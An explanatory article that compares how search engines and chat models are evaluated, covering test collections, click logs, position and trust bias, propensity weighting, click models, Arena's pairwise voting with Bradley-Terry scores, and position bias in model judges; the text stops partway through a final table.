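# What search ranking metrics teach about judging chat models

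## How search engines and chat models are scored

A search engine answers a query with a ranked list of documents that other people wrote, while a chat model (a large language model set up for conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) generates its own text. Developers of both need to know which of two versions of a system serves people better, and reading a handful of outputs isn't enough to tell. Search researchers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly by having people label documents. Much of the public ranking of chat models instead relies on people who read two answers to the same prompt and vote for one.

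### Search: labels and clicks

The standard way to score search systems is to run them all on the same test collection, a fixed set of documents, queries and relevance judgments. A relevance judgment is a label for how well one document answers one query, assigned by a person called an assessor. The collection that became the model for later ones was built in the early 1960s at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, where the librarian Cyril Cleverdon wanted to compare ways of indexing scientific papers. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes the procedure. For each of about 200 recent papers, Cleverdon asked the author for a question that summed up the problem the paper addressed. The authors then graded the works in their own reference lists, from 1 to 5, for relevance to that question. Cleverdon's students checked all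 1,400 documents in the collection against every question and went back to the authors with anything the reference lists had missed.

After that, scoring is mechanical. The researcher runs the questions through a system, collects the ranked lists and looks up each document's label. If seven of the first ten documents are relevant, precision at rank ten is 0.7.

Assessors can check every document in a collection of 1,400 abstracts, but not in a newspaper archive. According to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, operators of commercial systems doubted by 1990 that results from such small collections would carry over to their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology responded with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that began in 1992. Its standard collections held 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, so assessors read only the pool, the documents gathered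 from the top results of the participating systems. Each topic specified what counted as relevant. For example, the notes for a topic on how foreign textile imports affected the US textile industry listed dyeing, spinning, knitting and weaving as in scope.

TREC's early assessors labeled each document either relevant or not relevant. Sanderson reports that they were told to count a document as relevant if any part of it was, however small. In a search on textile imports, a long article on the subject and a trade digest with one useful sentence would therefore get the same label. Graded judgments like Cleverdon's distinguish the two. Some measures use these grades, such as NDCG, which rewards rankings that put highly relevant documents near the top.

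Researchers can reuse the assessors' labels to score systems that did not exist when the labels were made. In an example from Voorhees, the developers of SMART, a retrieval system that took part in the first eight TRECs, kept a frozen copy of each year's version and ran every copy on every year's collection. The later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. The raw yearly scores could not have shown this improvement because the collection also changed each year.

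Evaluating search engines with test collections involves a good deal of simplification. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists the standard assumptions, including that relevance to the topic is a reasonable proxy for usefulness and that one set of judgments can represent all users. It also cites a 2006 experiment by Turpin and Scholer as the first demonstration that test collections may reflect real use poorly.

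Click logs are the other main source of evidence. A log records the query, the results the engine showed, their order and the ones the user opened. The data comes from people with a real need, and collecting more doesn't require hiring assessors. But a click is weaker evidence of relevance than an assessor's judgment, because the user clicks after seeing a title and a snippet, before reading the page, and can only click on results the engine showed. Alaofi and colleagues add that click data is noisy and carries little information about who the users were.

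### Chat: votes between two answers

Arena is a public website that ranks models by votes between anonymous answers. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), included a leaderboard based on about a week of votes, with the open model Vicuna-13B in first place. The site later became a company called LMArena, which announced its present name in January 2026 (Arena, 2026).

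Arena ranks chat models using battles, each a comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt. A visitor enters any prompt, and two models selected by the site answer side by side without their names shown. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists these as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also pick models by name to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes do not count towards the public ranking.

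On November 22, 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. In June 2026, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, which also ranks image and video generators, had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) favour comparing pairs of answers over marking each out of ten, because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. Later evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that never changed, from May 2023 to August 2024, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the period with the most votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked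 a winner showed no trend. The crowd's preference between two given models therefore held steady even as its standard for an acceptable answer changed.

### From votes to a score

Millions of pairwise votes do not make a ranking by themselves, since most models have met only some of the others and have met them unequally often. Arena fills the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

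P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one is stronger by 0.5, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.607), or 62%. To fit the strengths, a computer searches for the values that would have made the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 63 battles out of 100, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 63/37, about 0.53.

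The assumption behind the formula starts to matter with three models. Suppose A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time. The gaps add up to 1.06, so the formula predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Real votes may differ, because C might be good at exactly the things A is bad at, and a single number per model cannot represent that. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with a suitable correction, the error bars stay valid when the formula is only roughly true. This supports the average ranking but not the prediction about A and C.

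Arena first used Elo ratings from chess, which adjust both players' scores after every game and so give recent games more weight. This suits people, whose skill changes. In *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 post, LMSYS explained that it changed its method because most models on the site stay fixed. The order of votes should therefore not matter, and a single calculation over the whole history gives steadier scores. In the same post, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

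The published scores still look like chess ratings. The constants in Arena's early notebook, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, are a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1,000. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and one unit of Bradley-Terry strength comes to 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. Here is a conversion with real scores. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far cheaper model, had 1,436. The gap is 91 points, or 0.52 in strength, and the formula turns that into an expected win rate of 63%, with ties split evenly. (This leaves aside the extra terms that Arena adds to the formula to adjust for style.)

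Scores at the top of the table are much closer together. Gemini 4 Carbon led the runner-up by 7 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. It led the fifteenth-place model by 34 points, or 55%, so voters comparing those two blind would be expected to prefer the lower-ranked model 45% of the time.

The scale also has no fixed zero. Adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,527 shows only how a model's answers compare with those of the other models on the leaderboard, not whether they are good. A relevance judgment is crude, but it rates the document itself.

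### Models as judges, and votes as training data

Collecting human votes takes time and money, so some evaluations use a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers or documents in place of a person. An early example is MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to a set of open-ended questions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a scalable way to approximate preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a temporary automatic rating while human votes are collected (Arena, 2026). Model judges are also used in search. According to Alaofi and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing team announced in May 2023 that it was using GPT-4 to produce relevance labels.

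Developers also use preference votes to train chat models, which complicates the votes' use in scoring. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. The formula is commonly Bradley-Terry again, with a and b now standing for the scores of two answers instead of two competitors. The developer then adjusts the chat model until its answers score higher. "Aligned" in this setting means that the developer has trained the chat model in some such way towards human preferences and stated rules.

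The votes that rank models and the votes that train them can come from the same place. Arena's *How It Works* states that the company shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models. Arena (2026) reported in October that it had trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million of the site's votes, together with rewards based on explicit criteria, and that the trained version reached second place on the site's live image leaderboard. The trained version may well be a better image model, but it learned from the votes of the same group of users who then ranked it.

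### One question, two kinds of answer

Take an everyday query: how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? A search engine returns a list, perhaps with a food-safety agency's page at the top, then a recipe blog, then a forum thread. Suppose that a chat model returns two tidy paragraphs: up to six days in a sealed container, and throw it out if it smells sour. (Agencies advise four days at most, and rice can make a person ill without smelling of anything.)

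Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, argue that evaluation built for lists does not suit generated answers. List-based measures assume a user who works down the results and stops when satisfied or frustrated. A generated answer gives the user no list to work down, because the system has already done the selecting and most of the reading. They propose keeping the document collection and the set of topics, but changing the model of the user and what assessors label. Their objection applies more strongly to ordinary chat, because they have in mind systems that cite retrieved sources, which plain chat answers often don't do.

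**A chat model writes new text each time.** The agency's page existed before anyone asked about rice, so an assessor can label it once and the label holds for every search engine that returns it. If the chat model is asked again, the wording will differ, and possibly the number of days. In Gienapp and colleagues' formal account, a search engine ranks a finite collection, while a language model in effect ranks the infinite set of all possible texts. TREC could treat documents that no assessor had seen as not relevant and do little harm, but under the same rule nearly every new generated answer would score zero. Arena avoids this problem by crediting each vote to the model instead of the text, but each new model then needs new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, whereas a new search engine can be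 scored on an old test collection in an afternoon.

A search engine can move the agency's page up or down, but it cannot make the page friendlier, longer or more confident. Website owners can and do rewrite their pages to rank higher, but their work is not what is being evaluated. A chat model writes its own answer, so training can change everything in it, including the tidy paragraphs and the confident tone. If voters tend to like confidence, training on their votes will produce more of it, whether or not the answer of six days is correct.

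**Voters compare two whole answers.** A list of search results gives the evaluator several things to label, and a weak result matters little if the user can skip to the next one. In a battle, the voter gives one verdict on two complete texts. Suppose the rival answer correctly says three days in one blunt sentence. A voter who prefers the longer answer may be rewarding its advice about containers, its manner or its wrong number, and the vote does not record which. An Arena vote combines into one choice all ten dimensions of usefulness that Gienapp and colleagues identify in generated answers, which they group under coherence, coverage, consistency, correctness and clarity. They suggest splitting answers into single statements for assessors to label.

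**The text can be false in ways its reader cannot see.** Web pages contain errors too, and TREC's assessors judged whether a document was about the topic, not whether it was true. But a list of search results shows where each page comes from, so a reader can trust the agency over the forum or notice that the two disagree. The chat answer presents everything in one voice, to someone who asked because they did not know how long rice keeps. Gienapp and colleagues distinguish two errors a model can make when it works from sources. It can misstate what a source says, or it can add something that no source contains. A voter who never opens the sources will catch neither. Arena has conceded, at least implicitly, that votes alone leave this out. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models on factual accuracy as well as preference.

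## Position bias in result lists and answer pairs

People click more on search results near the top, partly because the engine puts better documents there and partly because of the placement itself. A search engine that counts every click as a vote for a document will therefore mostly confirm its own ranking. Position bias is the effect of an item's placement, apart from its quality, on whether people click on it or prefer it. Paired chat answers also have positions, since one appears on the left of the screen or comes first in a model judge's prompt.

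### Where people look and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates using Google to answer ten questions. In the first phase, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, participants looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. They looked at lower results less often, with a sharp drop after the sixth or seventh, where most students had to scroll. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second only 57% of the time and at the fifth 9% of the time.

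The top result could have drawn extra clicks simply because Google usually put the best page first. The researchers tested this in a second phase, in which software between the browser and Google altered the results pages. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges then ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

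| Order shown | More relevant of the top two | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

In Google's order, the more relevant result got 19 of 20 such clicks when it was on top and 2 of 7 when it was second. If students had gone by relevance alone, the two shares would have been about the same. The swapped pages show the same pattern, with 15 of 16 clicks when the more relevant result was on top and 7 of 17 when it was second. These numbers are small, and because each student contributed several searches, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent clicks would be.

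Relevance still affected clicks, as students looked further down the reversed pages. The average clicked result was at rank 4.03 on those pages, compared with 2.66 on normal pages. But students also chose less relevant results when the order was reversed. Among clicks in the top five, the judges had ranked the chosen results 3.27 on average for reversed pages and 2.67 for the others. A click therefore depends on the other results on the page as well as on the result itself.

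*In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and others from much the same team, also concluded that students strongly favoured higher links even when the summaries there were less relevant. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated that experiment with 25 students in Germany in April 2016 for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance now decided what they clicked. Most of them were studying library and information management or related subjects, so they may have been warier than ordinary searchers. Position's effect on attention seems sturdier than its effect on clicks. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people also searched for longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the list.

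### Weighting clicks by the chance that someone looked

The examination hypothesis turns the finding about attention into a formula. Examination is the event that a user looks at a result at all. Under the hypothesis, people click on a result when they examine it and it is relevant to them:

P(click) = P(examined at rank) × P(relevant)

The probability of examination is the propensity. It depends only on the rank, while relevance depends only on the document, the query and the user. (Other click models let examination depend on more than rank, for instance on what the user has already clicked.)

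Click logs alone are not enough to determine the propensities. If people click on first results 30% of the time and on fifth results 3% of the time, part of that tenfold drop occurs because the fifth results are worse. *Position Bias in Features* (Demsyn-Jones, 2024) shows that raw click rates therefore exaggerate position bias.

An experiment can separate the two causes. Suppose that in a random half of searches the engine swaps the fifth result with the first. The documents that would normally come fifth now appear at both ranks, with the same relevance on average, so relevance cancels out of the ratio:

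click rate at rank 5 / click rate at rank 1 = propensity at rank 5 / propensity at rank 1

If these documents get clicks 30% of the time at rank 1 and 6% of the time at rank 5, the propensity at rank 5 is a fifth of the propensity at rank 1. Such an experiment yields only ratios, so researchers usually set the propensity at rank 1 to 1.0. Shuffling the whole list would also work, but it would give users much worse results during the experiment.

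Even small swaps can be hard to get approved at a company. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) tried to estimate position bias without swaps on the travel site Viator. They had GPT-4o-mini score each listing's relevance from 0 to 100, then compared click rates at different positions among listings with the same score. Viator shows results in a grid, and in its second row the estimated propensity rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth. A formula that falls steadily with rank can't represent that rise. The method works only if the model's score captures nearly all the relevance information used in the site's own ranking. Otherwise, among listings with the same score, the better ones will still be nearer the top.

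Once the propensities are known, inverse propensity weighting corrects for position bias by dividing each click by the propensity of the rank where the document appeared. Let R be the document's relevance and θ the propensity of that rank. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the expected value of one showing is θR. If each click counts as 1/θ instead, the expected value is R. This holds at every rank with a propensity above zero, so the average over showings at different ranks is an unbiased estimate of relevance.

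Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used inverse propensity weighting to train ranking systems. The weights let a developer score a new ranking with clicks users made on an old one. Queries don't have to repeat, because each click gets its own weight. The team estimated the propensities in a small pilot experiment that randomly swapped lower results into the top position. They report that the method substantially improved results on a working search engine.

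For example, suppose one document gets 30 clicks in 100 showings at rank 1, where the propensity is 1.0, and another gets 10 clicks in 100 showings at rank 5, where the propensity is 0.2. The first document is three times as good by raw clicks. After weighting, its estimated relevance is still 0.30, but each click on the second document counts five times, so the second document's estimate is 50/100, or 0.50, and it now ranks above the first.

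The reversal may be noise, because multiplying by five also multiplies the noise by five. The standard error is about 0.05 for the first estimate and 0.15 for the other, so the difference of 0.20 is barely larger than its own standard error of 0.16. The result also depends on the propensity. If the true value at rank 5 were 0.33, the two documents would be equally relevant. Demsyn-Jones found in simulations that weighted click rates can produce worse rankings than raw ones, and attributes this to the weighted rates' high variance and to errors in the propensities.

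Results in practice have been mixed. A ranking model that Petrov and colleagues trained with their weights did no better than Viator's existing model on standard NDCG for the top ten results. It scored about 2% higher on a version of NDCG that gives more weight to bookings made further down the list. The team had not yet tested it on live traffic. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) also reports mixed results on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

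### Trust bias

The examination hypothesis does not fit all of the 2005 data. Students looked at the top two results about equally often, so the two ranks should have had similar propensities. The more relevant result should therefore have done about as well in either place, but it did much worse in second. Joachims and colleagues called the top rank's remaining advantage trust bias. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) explains that trust in a ranking makes people more likely to click near the top even when they prefer another result (citing Joachims and colleagues and later work by Agarwal and colleagues, 2019).

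Dividing by propensities cannot remove the clicks that people make because they trust the top result. Suppose everyone examines the top result and clicks on it if it is relevant, and 20% click on it even if it is irrelevant. A document with a relevance of 0.25 then gets clicks in 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 40% of showings. The propensity is 1.0, so the weighted estimate is also 0.40. The correction has to subtract the click rate for irrelevant documents (0.20), then divide by the difference between the click rates for relevant and irrelevant documents (0.80), which gives (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes affine corrections of this form.

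Joachims and colleagues had suggested a cruder remedy: reading clicks as comparisons instead of grades. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, the analyst records a preference for the third over the second. The user has gone against the engine's order, so trust in that order cannot explain the choice. In the first phase of the study, these inferred preferences matched the judges' 81% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement between two judges. However, the rule only produces preferences that contradict the displayed order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel point out that systems trained on them tend to reverse the existing ranking unless the developer adds safeguards.

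### Showing two answers in both orders

Battles between chat models compare two answers, which avoids most of the examination problem because neither answer is ten places down a list. Position bias can still affect the result, since a model judge that receives both answers in full may change its verdict when their order is swapped.

An evaluator can check for position bias by asking the judge model twice, once in each order. This works less well with human judges, who would remember the first round. An answer that wins both times is recorded as the winner. If the same position wins both times, the evaluator usually records a tie. This keeps the bias from favoring either model, but a tie can then mean either that the answers are similar in quality or that the judge chose by position. With a strongly biased judge, nearly every comparison is a tie, so the evaluator collects two judgments per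 pair and learns almost nothing about the answers.

With human voters, a site can instead show each pair once and assign the sides at random. Two equally good models then each get the better side half the time and win half their battles, but the measured gap between unequal models shrinks. Suppose the true gap is 1 in log-odds, the unit of Bradley-Terry strength, which corresponds to a 73% win rate, and being on the left adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. The stronger model wins 95% of the time on the left (log-odds of 1 + 2 = 3) and 27% on the right (1 − 2 = −1), for an average of 61%. A Bradley-Terry fit that doesn't account for sides would estimate the gap as 0.45 instead of 1, so a lead of 174 points on Arena's scale would appear as 78.

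The gaps also shrink unevenly. With the same side effect, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.45 and a true gap of 2 becomes 1.05. If model A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the two measured gaps add up to 0.90, but the measured gap between A and C is 1.05. No single score per model can fit all three gaps. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *DIAL* that once a judge has a position bias, results averaged over the two orders no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model.

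A side effect of 2 is very large, since it would give the left answer 88% of the battles between equal models. With an effect of 0.2, the stronger model's win rate would fall only from 73.1% to 72.9%, so when the bias is small, randomising is nearly enough on its own.

When the bias is large, the remedy is to add a side term to the model:

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + s if A is on the left, and a − b − s if A is on the right

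Here a and b are the strengths, as before, and s is the advantage of the left side. The fit estimates all three from the votes. In the example, the stronger model's log-odds of winning were 3 on the left and −1 on the right. Half their sum is 1, the true gap in strength, and half their difference is 2, the left side's advantage.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, conclude from similar algebra that a judge has to see each item in both orders, because a single order leaves preference and bias mixed together. Cai and colleagues show that a leaderboard can separate the two even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose that A always appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Adding the three log-odds cancels the models' strengths and leaves 3s, where s is the position bias. The two results differ because Zhang and colleagues let each comparison have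 its own strength of preference, whereas Cai and colleagues assume one score per model. If one score per model does not fit the preferences, the calculation will include some of the misfit in its estimate of position bias.

### How biased the judges are

Zhang and colleagues tested three model judges on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. They set the judges to give their most likely output, so random variation should explain few of the changes in verdict between orders. The table covers the pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted. The last column uses the estimated bias to calculate the share of wins, excluding ties, that the summary shown second would get if the two were equally good.

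| Judge | Conflicting pairs | Chose the second both times | Chose the first both times | Expected wins for the second of two equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 55% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimate is compatible with no bias. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the tie rule would have turned at least 795 comparisons into ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges with different biases lets the biases cancel, but combining their own three judges would not show this, because all three lean towards the second summary. The three are also small, inexpensive models doing one kind of task, so the figures should not be generalized to all model judges.

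Cai and colleagues ran a broader test, with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of chat answers, again in both orders. The effect of position varied widely in size, and some judges favored the first answer while others favored the second. To see how this affects rankings, the team took the five judges whose verdicts flipped most often between orders and kept nearly all of the comparisons in one order only. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order then became much worse at predicting held-out human votes. Fits with a separate position term for each judge stayed stable, even after the team added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time.

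A constant side term is a simplification, because a judge may rely more on position when the answers are close. Cai and colleagues simulated side effects that varied from pair to pair but fitted a single value per judge. As the variation grew, agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. That was still better than the 0.89 from a limited set of human votes alone, and better than ignoring position.

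Human voters may be less prone to position bias than some model judges. In the early Arena records that Cai and colleagues used, voters who picked a winner chose answer "a" 2,771 times and answer "b" 2,659 times. If "a" appeared on the left and the site assigned sides at random, the left answer won 51% of these votes, which is close enough to half for chance to explain.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found position bias even when judges grade answers one at a time. They gave six judges a rubric listing what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing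 it 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Reordering the rubric changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders can improve a judge's agreement with human ratings. Among judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Strongly biased judges showed the clearest gains. For the others, removing the bias often made little difference to agreement, so a judge whose verdicts don't change with reordering may still match human ratings poorly.

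### Arena's correction of May 2026

Arena found two biases in a new source of votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its direct-chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly sampled models. On May 12 it began counting these votes on its leaderboards, and it planned to add votes from the preceding months gradually. The new votes come from longer and harder prompts, more of them about coding, and there are enough votes to narrow the error bars. Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote, so every counted vote from these sessions names a winner.

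In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage. So did any model from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the conversation. For instance, if a visitor had been chatting with one of Google's models, another Google model would have an edge in the battle that followed. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The changelog names the terms without printing a formula, but for a converted battle the natural form is:

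log-odds(left model wins) = a − b + s + g(x − y)

Here s is the left-side advantage and g the same-organisation advantage. The variable x is 1 if the left model comes from the same organisation as the earlier turns and 0 otherwise, and y is defined the same way for the right model. If both models come from that organisation, or neither does, the last term is zero. The fit estimates s and g from the votes together with the models' strengths, so the two terms absorb the biases instead of the models' scores. Arena does not report the size of either effect in the changelog, so outsiders cannot tell how much the correction changed the ranking.

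The same-organisation advantage resembles trust bias because something outside the item being judged influences the choice, either confidence in the search engine or the conversation so far. But it is harder to be sure that the same-organisation advantage is undeserved. Joachims and colleagues swapped the search results, so they knew when a result was at the top only because they had put it there. In direct chat, the visitor usually chose the model that wrote the earlier turns. Someone who chose a Google model may like the way Google's models write, and a related model may also continue more smoothly from text that resembles its own. In either case, the related model's answer could be the better one for that visitor.

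Arena's term removes the advantage whatever its cause. This makes sense for a ranking meant to serve everyone, because otherwise the companies whose models attract the most direct chats would get the advantage most often, much as documents at the top of a results page get the clicks that keep them there. But the correction may remove some real preference. It also applies the same value of g to every organisation, so if the advantage is larger for some companies than for others, part of it will remain in their models' scores.

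The cause of the left-side advantage is also unknown. People who came to talk to one model did not ask for a comparison, and some may pick an answer just to get on with the conversation. Zhang and colleagues prove that when evaluators can only choose A or B, it is impossible to separate their real preferences from the way they settle ties using the data alone. If people tend to click on the left when they see no difference, the left side will gain in close battles but hardly at all in lopsided ones. A constant correction for position would then be too small for close battles and too large for lopsided ones.

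### Why propensity weights do not carry over directly

Randomised placement and explicit bias terms work for both result lists and answer pairs because the evaluator controls the placement and can vary it independently of quality. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for missing observations. A document at rank 5 gets few clicks because few people looked at it, so each click is given more weight to account for the clicks the document would have received from people who never saw it. A voter in a battle normally sees both answers, so each answer's propensity, or probability of being seen, is 1, and the weighting leaves the position bias unchanged.

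However, voters may read only part of each answer. A propensity would then apply to a passage, such as the chance that a voter reaches the fourth paragraph. This would be hard to use because a vote contains no separate click on that paragraph to reweight. A deeper problem is that the model under test determines the length and order of its answer, so the chance that a voter reads a passage depends on the text being judged. In the rice example, a voter will probably notice the claim of six days if it opens the answer but may miss it if it follows three paragraphs on containers. A search engine, by contrast, ranks a document without changing its text, which makes it plausible to treat examination and relevance as separate.

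The evidence here on partial reading is indirect. The students in the 2005 study often clicked on the top result without looking at the next one, but they were choosing among summaries a few lines long, and nobody had asked them to compare. Arena's left-side advantage could arise because some visitors read the left answer and only skim the right one, or because they read both and click on the left whenever the two seem equal. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by planting the same error early in some answers and late in others, on either side of the screen, and recording how far voters scroll before they choose.

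## Click models and what user behaviour says about quality

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that people are equally likely to look at the fifth result whatever the first four contain. But someone who finds the answer at the top has no reason to go on, while someone who finds four poor results may keep looking. A click model describes the whole visit as a sequence of steps in which the user looks at a result, clicks or not, is satisfied or not, and then continues or stops. A search log contains only the clicks, so researchers fit a model to estimate the other steps.

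People who evaluate chat models from logs have a similar task. They see a user's next message, a retry or a thumbs up, and want to know whether the answer was good.

### Three models of a search session

The cascade model has the simplest sequence: users read down the list, click on the first result that appeals to them and leave. Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Comparison of Click Position-Bias Models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and found that this account explained position bias at the top ranks better than the others they tried. Let r1, r2 and r3 be the chances that a user who looks at the first, second and third results will click on them. Then

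P(click on the third result) = (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × r3

Each result further up the list adds one such factor. Suppose 1,000 people enter the rice query, which returns the food-safety agency's page first, a recipe blog second and a forum thread third.

| Result | Chance of a click if the user looks | People who look | People who click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency's page | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
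| Recipe blog | 0.4 | 500 | 200 |
| Forum thread | 0.2 | 300 | 60 |

The other 240 people leave without clicking. The forum thread's raw click rate is 6%, but only 300 people looked at it, so the cascade estimate is 60/300, or 20%. A propensity of 0.3 for third place would give the same estimate. The two methods give different estimates when the page at the top changes. If the engine replaces the agency's page with one that 90% of people click on, only 60 people in 1,000 reach the forum thread, although it is still in third place.

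Suppose that in one session the user clicks on the blog. Under the cascade model, this user saw the agency's page and rejected it, saw the blog and accepted it, and never saw the forum thread. The session therefore counts against the agency's page and in favour of the blog, and does not affect the estimate for the forum thread.

The model has an obvious limit, which *CLAX* (2025) points out: it can explain only one click per page, and people often click on several results. Dupret and Piwowarski (2008) allowed for this in *A User Browsing Model to Predict Search Engine Click Data from Past Observations*. In their model, the chance that a user looks at a result depends on its rank and on the rank of the last result the user clicked:

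P(click at rank i) = a × γ(i, k)

Here a is the result's attractiveness, the chance that someone who looks at it will click, and γ(i, k) is the chance that a user looks at rank i when their last click was at rank k (k = 0 if there was none). A list of ten results needs 55 values of γ, compared with ten propensities in the simpler model. The extra values can represent, for example, a user who returns from the third result and glances at the fourth but not the eighth.

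Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, separated what attracts a click from what the user finds afterwards. Each page has an attractiveness a and a satisfaction rate s, the chance that someone who clicks on it gets what they wanted. Satisfied users stop, and the rest continue with probability γ:

P(look at the next result | looked at this one) = γ × (1 − a × s)

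The model's estimate of relevance is a × s. Suppose the recipe blog has a catchy title that attracts 80% of the people who see it but satisfies only a quarter of those who click. Its relevance is 0.20. If the agency's page attracts 50% and satisfies 80% of them, its relevance is 0.40, so it ranks above the blog despite getting fewer clicks from the people who see it. (The click chain model, which *InfoRank* (2024) uses to simulate clicks, makes a similar move with a single relevance value: the more relevant the clicked page, the more its chance of ending the search counts.)

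The log doesn't directly record whether users were satisfied. A common shortcut is to assume that users keep clicking until they are satisfied, so the last click in a session is the one that satisfied them. The estimate of s is then the share of a page's clicks that were the last in their session. This method wrongly counts a user who clicks on a useless page and gives up as satisfied.

### Testing the models on a different ranking

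Researchers usually test a click model in two ways. They check how well it predicts clicks in a held-out part of the log, and they rank documents by its relevance estimates and compare the ranking with assessors' labels, typically using NDCG. The usual measure for predictions is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the user did. A model that always predicts correctly with certainty has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives every click a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

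Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, found that the model that predicts clicks best can produce the worst rankings. This happened with a neural network that learned click sequences directly, on logs from both the Russian search engine Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver. On the Yandex log, ranking documents by plain click rate gave an NDCG of 0.816 for the top ten, against 0.763 for the user browsing model and 0.753 for the dynamic Bayesian network. On the Naver log, the best rankings came from a baseline that ignored clicks on individual documents and only counted how often, and how high up, the engine had shown each one.

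This is probably because the engines were already good. If the best documents are usually at the top, a method that mistakes prominence for relevance will still put them in roughly the right order. Deffayet and colleagues tested this with simulated users, whose behaviour did not exactly follow any of the click models. They fitted each model to clicks on near-ideal rankings, then used it to predict clicks on the same documents in reverse order, with the least relevant first.

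| Model | NDCG for the top three | Perplexity on similar rankings | Perplexity on reversed rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain click rate | 0.85 | 1.303 | 1.349 |
| Fixed propensity per rank | 0.75 | 1.304 | 1.303 |
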